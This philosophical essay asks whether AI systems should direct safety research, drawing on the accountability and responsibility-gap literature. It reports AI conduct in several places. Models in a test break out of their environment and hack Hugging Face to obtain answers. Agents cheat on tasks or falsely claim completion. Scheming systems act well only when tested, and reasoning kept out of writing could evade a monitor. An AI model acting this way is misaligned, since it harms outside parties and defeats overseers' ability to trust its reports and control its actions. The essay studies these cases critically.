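A supporter of AI direction might argue that the vote is unnecessary. Estlund believes that people can be under an authority they never accepted if it would have been wrong of them to refuse it. If an AI director would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, refusing its authority might be wrong. But Estlund also requires that people with any reasonable point of view can recognise the value of the procedure, so a supporter would first have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the system is superior. A vote can't establish this, because it shows only that a majority is convinced.

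The majority's power also has limits, which Christiano derives from the same principle of public equality that he uses to justify democracy. An assembly that voted to take away some citizens' right to vote would undermine the basis of its own authority. Permanently giving an AI system the direction of research could be objectionable for a similar reason, since it would deny later citizens the say that present citizens had used. A four-year term avoids that problem so long as people can still end it in practice.

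A national vote doesn't help people who live in other countries. If an AI system's choices about what to study led a company to release a dangerous model, the harm could reach countries that had no part in the vote. The United States has less than 5% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave more than 95% of the people at risk without a say.

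## Whether someone must answer for the choice of research

If an AI research director's choices hurt people who had no vote on it, they could still demand that somebody explain those choices and bear the consequences. They would be demanding accountability, which differs from legitimacy, the right to make the decision. A burglar on trial is accountable for entering a house he had no right to enter. Jurors have the right to reach a verdict, but in many countries they never have to explain it. Voters might likewise give an AI system the right to direct safety research and then find that nobody could answer for its choices.

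### An actor, a forum and a consequence

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The chatbot company's research director studied escape but not emotional dependence. If users came to harm, a committee could ask her why she had passed over dependence, whether she had read the complaints, and what would have changed her mind. If her answers were bad, she could lose her job and her reputation.

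An AI director could do some of this. It could give reasons, perhaps at greater length than a busy manager would, and a committee could question it for days. Its account of its reasons may not match whatever produced the choice, but people's accounts have the same weakness. Making it face consequences is harder. The company could retrain the system or switch it off, which might correct the fault more reliably than firing a person would, but it isn't clear that either would matter to the system. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), the philosopher Marc Champagne compares autonomous robots to sociopaths because neither is moved by blame.

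If the only purpose of imposing consequences is to improve conduct, it doesn't matter that the system is indifferent to them, because retraining improves its conduct anyway. But if wrongdoers owe it to their victims to suffer some loss, the committee has to find a person who can suffer it.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be no such person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for this roughly as follows:

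1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

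One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own program since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake.

An AI research director might gradually stop funding studies of emotional dependence because they seldom gave clear results, without anyone at the company intending or foreseeing this. But the second premise is weaker for a research agenda than for a lift. The lift strands the executive before anyone can help, whereas an agenda takes months to carry out and managers can read it first. Managers who can review the system's choices don't have to predict them.

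Matthias anticipated this kind of reply. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and observes that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Similarly, a laboratory would probably let an AI system set its research agenda because the system judged better or faster than its staff, and staff review would then be least able to catch the system's mistakes.

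Neglected research can also go unnoticed by the people it affects. The stranded executive knows that the lift failed, but a dependent user may never learn that a laboratory considered studying her problem and decided against it. She would then have no reason to ask anyone why.

### Two conditions for human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what it takes for people to remain in control of a machine and responsible for what it does. They wrote mainly about weapons that select their own targets, but they meant their account to apply more widely. Its two conditions are called tracking and tracing.

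Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if these had been different. One program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies failed this requirement. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

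An AI research director that had learned to favour projects with quick, clear results would have a similar fault. Its agenda would look sensible as long as those projects were also the important ones. A laboratory could test for this by giving the system invented evidence that dependence harmed ten times as many people as previously thought, and checking whether its agenda changed.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets the whole condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the engineers who trained a laboratory's AI director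 might know that it neglects problems without a benchmark, but assume that the research managers allow for this. The managers, who expect to answer for the agenda, might not know about the bias.

Neither condition requires a person to choose the research. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can control an outcome through a machine and some time before it occurs. A manager who understood an AI director well, had checked that its choices followed the right reasons, and accepted that she would answer for those choices could meet both conditions without picking any projects herself.

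The conditions for meaningful control also don't guarantee good ends. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. An AI directing research could likewise follow its managers' reasons faithfully even if they mostly wanted an early release. Whose reasons it should follow is again a question of legitimacy.

### When a safety test harms outsiders

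In July 2026 a safety test at OpenAI harmed another company. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the models left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solutions to the test.

People at OpenAI chose the test and lowered the safeguards, and the models chose to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave the first public account after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, but it couldn't tell whose model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked for complete records of what the models had done. As of *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026),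 OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to release them. OpenAI had decided how much to explain, and Hugging Face had no easy way to make it say more.

Courts have more power to demand answers. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

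California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed test environment and without enough oversight.

The models seem to have failed the tracking condition. They pursued the score OpenAI had told them to pursue, but not the test's purpose, which was to find out what they could do. The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree, roughly, about whether anyone met the tracing condition. If OpenAI's staff understood what the models might do, they can be held responsible and there is no gap. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, the case is more like the lift. Some security researchers think the cause was a badly configured test environment,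 which would also be traceable to people.

Bonta can object to particular decisions because people made them. Suppose an AI director had decided to run the test and lower the safeguards. Bonta could still ask OpenAI's managers why they had trusted the AI with such decisions, and they might have an excellent answer, such as several years of good results. But they would not have told him why the AI ran this test in this way. People can therefore answer fully for delegating a choice without explaining the choice itself.

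### Direction in name only

A company might try to prevent this by having a person approve every study. Suppose its agents send one manager 300 proposals a week, and each takes two hours to assess properly. In a 40-hour week she can properly assess 20, and if she has to decide on all 300, she has eight minutes for each.

A person who has eight minutes to review each proposed study will probably approve nearly all of them, because that is seldom enough time to find a good reason to refuse. She will also feel pressure to hurry, since AI agents sit idle while she reads. She nominally directs the research, and when a study harms someone, her name is on the approval.

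Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the technology's reputation. American aviation rules, for instance, make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, although software controls it for most of a typical flight.

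Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. But her job was to watch a machine that seldom required intervention and to take over at the last moment, and research on pilots had already shown that people do this badly.

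The person closest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish points out that investigators had been working for months before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians couldn't have seen the malfunction. Investigators might protect the manager from blame too, if they took the time to find out how many proposals she had approved that week as well as whose name was on the form.

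She could instead assess 20 proposals chosen at random and let the others through. If 30 of the 300 shared a fault, she would have nearly a 90% chance of catching at least one and could then correct the system. If only one proposal was disastrous, her chance of catching it would be 20 in 300, or about 7%. She could honestly answer for the system's general tendencies but not for each study, so the company shouldn't have her sign all 300 as if she could.

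Some philosophers think people can take on responsibility voluntarily. Champagne says that he and Ryan Tonkens argued in an earlier paper that a person can accept blame in advance for what a robot does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether someone could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring it. If the manager freely agreed to take the blame, she could hardly call it unfair, though her agreement wouldn't be very free if she would lose her job by refusing. Even if she agreed freely, she would have no more control over the research and nothing more to tell the people it harmed.

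### Making developers pay

Courts could hold developers liable for whatever their AI systems do, in which case people might not need to direct the research. According to Champagne, the philosopher Peter Königs argues that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse people who were careless or malicious in building or using it. Königs thinks a gap in responsibility can arise only where nobody was at fault, and that such gaps needn't worry us much.

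Champagne objects first that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This seems hasty, because when lightning kills someone, nobody is responsible, and few people think that justice has failed. His second objection is that nothing links the decisions of a truly autonomous machine to its makers. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, something like free will. Companies train their research agents, give them goals and set their budgets, so Königs seems to be right about systems of that kind.

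It may still be hard to win a case. Weil, a legal scholar, explains that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained them. That rule doesn't cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. This is difficult when there is no settled view of what reasonable care with such models involves and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

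Weil would treat AI developers like keepers of wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show who made which decision or who should have known better. A company would have the same financial reason to avoid harm whether people or an AI system directed its research.

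The rule would work much better for a test that damages an identifiable company than for research that nobody did. A user harmed by emotional dependence might have to show that the missing study would have found the danger and led the company to prevent it. And no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Someone can also pay for a harm without explaining it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that distinguishes between having no one to pay for a harm, no one to blame for it, and no one to give a public account of it. Strict liability deals with payment. But a company can settle a case without saying why it ran a test, and a court that doesn't need to establish fault has less reason to ask.

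### Choices nobody should have to answer for

Danaher himself thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome when they spare people tragic choices, in which obligations conflict so badly that every option leaves some moral stain. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her unfairly. If a machine decided, nobody would carry that burden, provided people didn't then look for someone to blame.

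He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too many moral decisions may lose their ability to make them.

Deciding which harms to leave unstudied could be a tragic choice, though choosing between two training methods isn't. One of Danaher's examples is dividing money among hospital systems, which is fairly similar to dividing it between research on escape and research on dependence. But handing the choice of research to an AI would probably relieve less of a burden, because a research director may never meet the users whose problem she passed over, whereas a doctor sees the patient who doesn't get the ventilator. If anything, the director may feel the weight of the choice too little. The users would also lose the person they could have questioned about it.

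Danaher discusses Di Nucci's view that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is terrible, and that people shouldn't blame anyone for tragic choices. He accepts that a company could abuse this argument by calling a convenient choice tragic. He therefore wants open deliberation before anyone delegates, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate victims of unexpected harm. These safeguards preserve a good deal of accountability, because somebody has to justify letting the machine decide before it does so.

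### A claim to an answer

In the original comparison, Laboratories P and A harmed nobody. Suppose instead that both left emotional dependence unstudied, and that the same number of users came to harm in each case. Both pay the same compensation and correct the mistake equally fast. At P, the research director meets the users and explains her decision. At A, the managers say that an AI system made the decision, that they had good reason to trust it, and that they don't know why it passed over dependence.

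Holding people to account can deter carelessness and expose mistakes, but those benefits are equal in this comparison. So if accountability is only a means to better conduct, A's users have no complaint that P's users don't also have.

Yet people who have been harmed often seem to have a claim to an answer. Suppose a child dies because of a mistake at a hospital. The hospital compensates the parents and changes its procedures so that the mistake can't happen again, but refuses to tell them what went wrong. The parents would surely have grounds to feel wronged, even though an explanation would prevent no further deaths.

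An instrumentalist could say that an explanation would relieve the parents' distress, which is also a result. But a convincing false story might relieve it just as well, and the hospital would still owe the parents a true explanation. The instrumentalist might answer that this only shows that lying is wrong. That reply is reasonable, and the example doesn't settle the matter, but the lie seems wrong partly because these parents, unlike a curious stranger, were entitled to the truth.

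Delangue's response to the break-in is weaker evidence than it first appears. He asked for full disclosure instead of suing, which sounds as if he thought he was owed an answer. But his reasons were instrumental. He wanted the records so that researchers could study the models' behaviour, and he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences.

If the claim is genuine, accountability has value even when the results are equal. But in the original comparison, it would favour P only if people whom a laboratory had endangered but not harmed were also entitled to an explanation.

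The claim also doesn't require humans to direct the research. A's managers fail to meet its requirement because they can't say why the system passed over dependence. If they had understood its reasons and endorsed them before the research began, they could explain the choice to the users and apologise for it, though this leaves open how much they would have to understand. An apology from the system would mean little if it couldn't regret anything. And if P's director were the manager with 300 proposals a week, she could tell the users only that she had spent eight minutes on the decision. The users would get a better answer from Laboratory A if its managers had studied its agenda and were prepared to defend it.

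## Whether receiving findings is as good as understanding them

Laboratory A's managers could answer for its agenda only if they understood the reasons for their AI director's conclusions, and not just that the conclusions were right. Yet people take most of what they know about science on trust. Most couldn't show that the earth goes around the sun, and this doesn't seem to harm them. If AI systems did all the safety research and reliably told people the results, it isn't obvious what people would lose.

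### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose an AI director reports that a new coding assistant is safe to use on a company's network. The report's reason is that the assistant can't plan an attack without first writing the plan out, and a monitoring program reads everything it writes and stops it if a plan looks dangerous. Three managers believe the report, which is correct. Ana has read only the verdict, Ben has also read the reason and can repeat it, and Chloe understands the reason.

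The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. On her account, a manager understands why the assistant is safe if she can:

- follow the explanation when somebody gives it
- explain in her own words why the assistant is safe
- work out that it is safe from the facts about written plans and the monitor
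- pick out those facts as the reason, once she knows that it is safe
- draw the right conclusion about a similar system where the facts are a little different
- find the right reason when she hears that such a system is safe or unsafe

Ben can follow the explanation, but he may be unable to do much else on the list. Suppose the company speeds up the assistant by having it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Chloe can tell that the finding no longer holds, because the monitor can't read a plan that the assistant never wrote. Ben may be reassured to hear that the monitor is still running. Ana can't tell whether this change matters more than a new menu colour would.

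Some philosophers doubt that knowing and understanding differ so much. According to Kunihisa Morita, Emily Sullivan argues that knowing something also requires the abilities on Hills's list. If so, Ana needs those abilities too, and Chloe has more of them. The dispute matters little to a laboratory, which needs somebody with Chloe's abilities either way.

### Mistakes that look right

Chloe's abilities are also useful when a report is wrong to begin with. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues that AI agents could mislead a laboratory without meaning to runs roughly as follows:

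1. Before releasing a new AI system, a laboratory needs a good estimate of the chance that the system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results show and how they fit together.
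3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments. Agents that learn from people's approval will therefore make mistakes too, mostly of the kinds that people fail to notice.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. In alignment research, the laboratory might find out only after it had released a dangerous system.
5. So a laboratory could check its agents' work extensively and still be confident in a safety assessment that was badly wrong.

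One of their examples is an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test to the model, which might then behave well only because it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

In another example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that a new system isn't scheming. To add some invented numbers, suppose the odds start out even and each paper doubles the odds that the system is honest. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to

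2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

which puts the risk of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times higher, though each paper may have reasoned correctly from its assumption.

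The argument is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those tests show that agents can misreport their work in ways people could catch, but the argument is about mistakes that nobody catches. Human researchers also make lasting mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that mistakes in AI research are likely to be harder to spot.

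Somebody who had understood the ten papers would be more likely to notice their shared assumption than somebody who had only read ten verdicts. But if agents' mistakes cluster where human judgment is weakest, a reviewer could feel that she understood a bad argument and approve it with more confidence than if it had baffled her. Understanding in Hills's sense requires a correct explanation, which a feeling of understanding doesn't guarantee.

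Bowkis and colleagues think that solutions for very advanced systems may rely on concepts so unfamiliar that no human could follow the argument. Where people could understand the research but there is too much to read, they suggest having an agent regularly condense it into a few new papers. A separate agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the better the summary. People could then study a handful of papers instead of thousands, regardless of who had chosen what to research.

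### Answers without practice

Relying on AI may also stop people from developing the abilities they need to catch such mistakes. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better during practice than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse than them in an exam without the chatbot. A third group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. They scored 127% better than the students without AI in practice and about the same in the exam.

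Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), ran a smaller experiment in which 52 software developers wrote code using an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much the same skill as checking an AI's work. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain things did better in the quiz than those who left the coding to it, but they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

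Both experiments involved people learning something new over a short time. They are a reason to worry about how a laboratory would train new researchers, but they don't show that an experienced researcher who read AI findings for ten years would lose her judgment. The results with the hint-giving chatbot suggest that the damage depends on how people use AI, and a laboratory could presumably design its tools to teach.

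### Proofs that nobody follows

So far, understanding has protected against mistakes and changed circumstances. In the equal-results comparison, Laboratory A doesn't need that protection from its staff, because its AI director would notice the shared assumption and the faster assistant as quickly as the people in Laboratory P would. Mathematics is an easier case for asking whether anything else is missing, because a computer can certify that a result is correct even if nobody understands why.

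It does this with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks a proof step by step down to basic axioms. The proof has to be written in a formal language the program can read. Before proof assistants, other mathematicians had to check a proof by reading it, and sometimes they couldn't. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, but couldn't certify all of it, so Hales turned to a computer check. Proofs too long for anyone to check by hand therefore existed before AI wrote any.

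On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The papers concern 372 open problems, and OpenAI says it has formalised 300 of the main results in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that by 8 October OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others.

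Some mathematicians were impressed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote of a result related to the Riemann hypothesis that a human who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Others couldn't make sense of what they read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems. He told her that if it had come to him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, mocked the release as a list of obscure facts that might be true and that nobody can understand.

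Machine checking doesn't entirely remove the need for understanding. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Lee points out that AI-generated formalisations have gone wrong. Similarly, people wouldn't need to follow a proof that an AI system was "safe", but the proof would be of little use to them if they didn't know which dangers the definition of "safe" covered.

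### What mathematics is for

Even if the statements are right too, and every theorem is certainly true, the mathematician William Thurston would still have thought something was missing. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding," and argued that mathematicians don't exist to turn out theorems. Collas (2026) takes up this line in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* and calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work.

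Thurston had learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The theorems were correct, but other mathematicians began to leave the subject instead of building on them, though he thought it still had plenty of good questions. He concluded that he had been giving people answers when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves.

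A declaration by 25 Fields medallists, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), takes a similar view. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The declaration appeared in September, days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

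In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but not with its view of what mathematics is for. He says some mathematicians mainly want to understand things and solve problems along the way, while others mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that. He says he is one of those who might feel that the declaration calls their temperament wrong. Leading mathematicians therefore disagree about whether understanding is the main goal, even though the case for that view is strongest in mathematics.

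Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He adds that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it for users with no expertise. Nguyen's employer builds AI systems, but his comparison is reasonable. It applies, though, to people who want to use knowledge, such as a sailor finding her position, rather than to people who want to understand how the stars and planets move.

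Part of the mathematicians' case for understanding is that it is useful. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that understanding how the world works helps make life meaningful, but he thinks the deeper reason to care about it is that understanding and usefulness can't be separated. A thought experiment can set usefulness aside. Two worlds have the same certified theorems, technology and future discoveries, but people understand the mathematics in only one of them. Someone who still prefers that world values understanding for its own sake, and many mathematicians probably would prefer it.

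This preference may be sound and still matter little in AI safety. If Thurston is right, mathematics that nobody understood would have failed at its purpose. But the purpose of safety research is to protect people, and a vaccine protects people who couldn't explain how it works. Chloe's understanding of the coding assistant may be worth having for its own sake, like an understanding of tides or bees, but few people would accept a noticeably more dangerous assistant to get it.

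### Taking moral judgments on trust

Hills's work suggests a different reason for wanting people to understand some of what an AI director decides. She thinks relying on someone else's word is more troubling in ethics than in matters of fact. In one of her examples, a woman stops thinking about whether it is wrong to eat meat and just believes a reliable friend who says it is. If the friend is right, the woman now does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and she can't justify it to anyone else.

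The chatbot company's managers could be in this position if an AI director told them that escape mattered more than emotional dependence. They might fund the right study but be able to tell a lonely user only that the system had weighed it up. The results would be the same either way, so they wouldn't show her loss. Hills's argument thus gives understanding a value even when the results are equal, at least where research involves deciding how bad different harms are. It doesn't apply to finding out which training method works best, where trusting a reliable source seems harmless.

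But the managers could get this kind of understanding without directing the research, by reading the system's reasons, testing them against their own judgment and coming to agree. It is less clear whether reading would be enough. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience in moral understanding. Someone who has spent a lonely winter talking to a chatbot may grasp what is bad about dependence in a way that no written explanation conveys. If so, a laboratory has a reason to consult such people about which harms to study, though it could do so without letting them decide.

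### Does understanding require direction?

To support human direction in general, the argument needs a further step:

1. It is good for people to understand the findings of safety research.
2. People can understand the findings only if they direct the research.
3. So it is good for people to direct the research.

People can understand research without directing it. Physics students understand relativity, though none of them chose the problems Einstein worked on. In the experiments with Turkish students and software developers, someone else set the tasks for every group, including the groups that learned most.

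People can also direct research that they don't understand. Ministers set the budgets for cancer research without knowing much biochemistry. Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this at a late stage of automation, when AI agents propose the research and people direct it at a high level, as a funding body does when it evaluates the results of its grants. These people would in a sense be directing the research, but they might understand its findings no better than Ana understands her coding assistant.

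A more modest defense of human direction is that researchers learn what a field's answers mean by choosing its questions. A researcher who has had to choose between two lines of research has thought about what each could show, what it would miss and why anyone would care, so she may read a result differently from someone who only receives it.

Gowers has a story that fits. At about eleven he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He started with cubes and simplified further by writing down the differences between successive ones:

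| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences of the differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

He noticed that the differences always end in a constant, which for *n*th powers is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers up to *n*, so 6 for cubes). This didn't help him prove the theorem. But he says that when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

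The story is evidence that exploring a subject helps people understand it, though Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from memory, and nobody can say how well another education would have served him. It is weaker evidence about direction, because Gowers both chose his own simplifications and did all the arithmetic, and either could have helped. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the Fields medallists, says in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* that being dropped on the summit of Everest from the air is very different from climbing it. This comparison is also weaker evidence about direction, because a climber who follows a guide still climbs the mountain without choosing the route.

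There is some experimental evidence on choice, and it isn't encouraging for the defender. In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), Klahr and Nigam studied 112 schoolchildren learning to design fair experiments, in which only one thing changes at a time. Some children designed experiments without guidance, while a teacher showed the others good and bad examples and explained them. Of the taught children, 77% mastered the method, compared with 23% of those who worked alone. The few who discovered it themselves were no better at later using it to judge science posters than those who had mastered it with a teacher. But the teachers already knew the method. At the edge of a field, nobody can teach the answer, except perhaps an AI system, so choosing badly and finding out why may be a larger part of learning there. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which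 would compare researchers who chose their projects with equally able researchers who carried out someone else's.

Cohn thinks people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask mathematicians questions and take away the answers. If he is right, people who want to go on directing safety research have to understand it. That is a good reason to maintain human understanding in a laboratory that people direct, but it doesn't show that this understanding would disappear if they didn't direct it.

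People seem to need some freedom to ask their own questions to understand anything. Chloe might want to see what the coding assistant does with the monitor switched off, in a sealed test environment, even if the AI director already has the answer. Laboratory A could set aside part of its budget for experiments like that, which people would choose in order to learn. They would direct a small part of the research, and the AI system could direct the rest.

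### Who has to understand

Requiring everyone to understand every safety finding would be unrealistic. Most passengers can't explain why an aircraft stays up, and they lose little as long as some engineers can. The public has a better claim to understand how a laboratory weighed the harms, which takes little technical knowledge.

A body of specialists is probably enough to check results and notice changed circumstances, and no one specialist needs to understand everything. Nguyen mentions the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A group can understand something collectively if each member can explain a part. Shared assumptions like the one behind the ten papers are a problem for this arrangement, since everyone may think that checking them is someone else's job.

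Specialists also have to be trained. In the declaration, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* gives in Romanian, the medallists say that training serves to develop understanding and the ability to ask new questions, as well as to produce an answer. Students get that training partly by working on unsolved problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's October release had wiped out the whole research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. A safety laboratory that gave every tractable problem to agents could similarly end up with senior staff who understood its methods and nobody to succeed them. It could avoid this by leaving some problems for people to solve, even if they took longer.

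Everyone else would have to take the specialists' word, just as the specialists might take an AI system's. An instrumentalist could reasonably ask why it is better to rely on a few people than on a machine. The AI director may well understand its findings by Hills's test, since it can explain them, draw the conclusions and handle changed cases, perhaps better than Chloe can. If all that matters is that somebody or something understands, Laboratory A lacks nothing. Those who disagree might say that understanding is good for the person who has it, which is a claim about how people's lives go. They also have a practical reason to want human specialists. An AI director could notice that a change in a coding assistant had made an old finding worthless, but it would be a poor judge of whether a change in itself had done the same.

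## Why people might value steering their own future

If understanding something is good for a person, choosing what to investigate may be too. People would then have a reason to direct safety research even if an AI system would reach the same findings and explain them perfectly.

Defenders of this view tend to conflate two possible losses. Researchers might lose an activity that gives their lives meaning, and humanity might lose control over something that shapes what it becomes. A researcher who retired happily would avoid the personal loss but still share in humanity's.

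### A protest at NeurIPS

In December 2025 a panel at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, discussed how to replace people at every level of the scientific process. Julian Togelius (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, stood up and told the panellists that what they were doing was evil. He recounts in a blog post, *Please, don't automate science!*, that he said the room was full of people, mostly young, who loved research, and asked why the panel wanted to take away their chance to contribute.

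One panellist asked Togelius whether he really preferred the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer. He replied that people will cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure wouldn't be worth it if people could never do science again. He considers adding to humanity's knowledge the most meaningful thing people can do. A drawback of his position is that some patients would die waiting for the slower cure.

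Togelius objects only to what he calls strong automation, which makes people redundant. He accepts weak automation, in which people keep important roles, since he works on such tools himself. When some listeners told him that science would always need people, he said he hoped so. He has since tried something close to strong automation. In *Where we're at* (2026), a message to fellow games researchers, he describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to think up a study, run it and write the paper. A colleague who skimmed the paper replied that the related-work section was "really poor" and the findings weren't significant.

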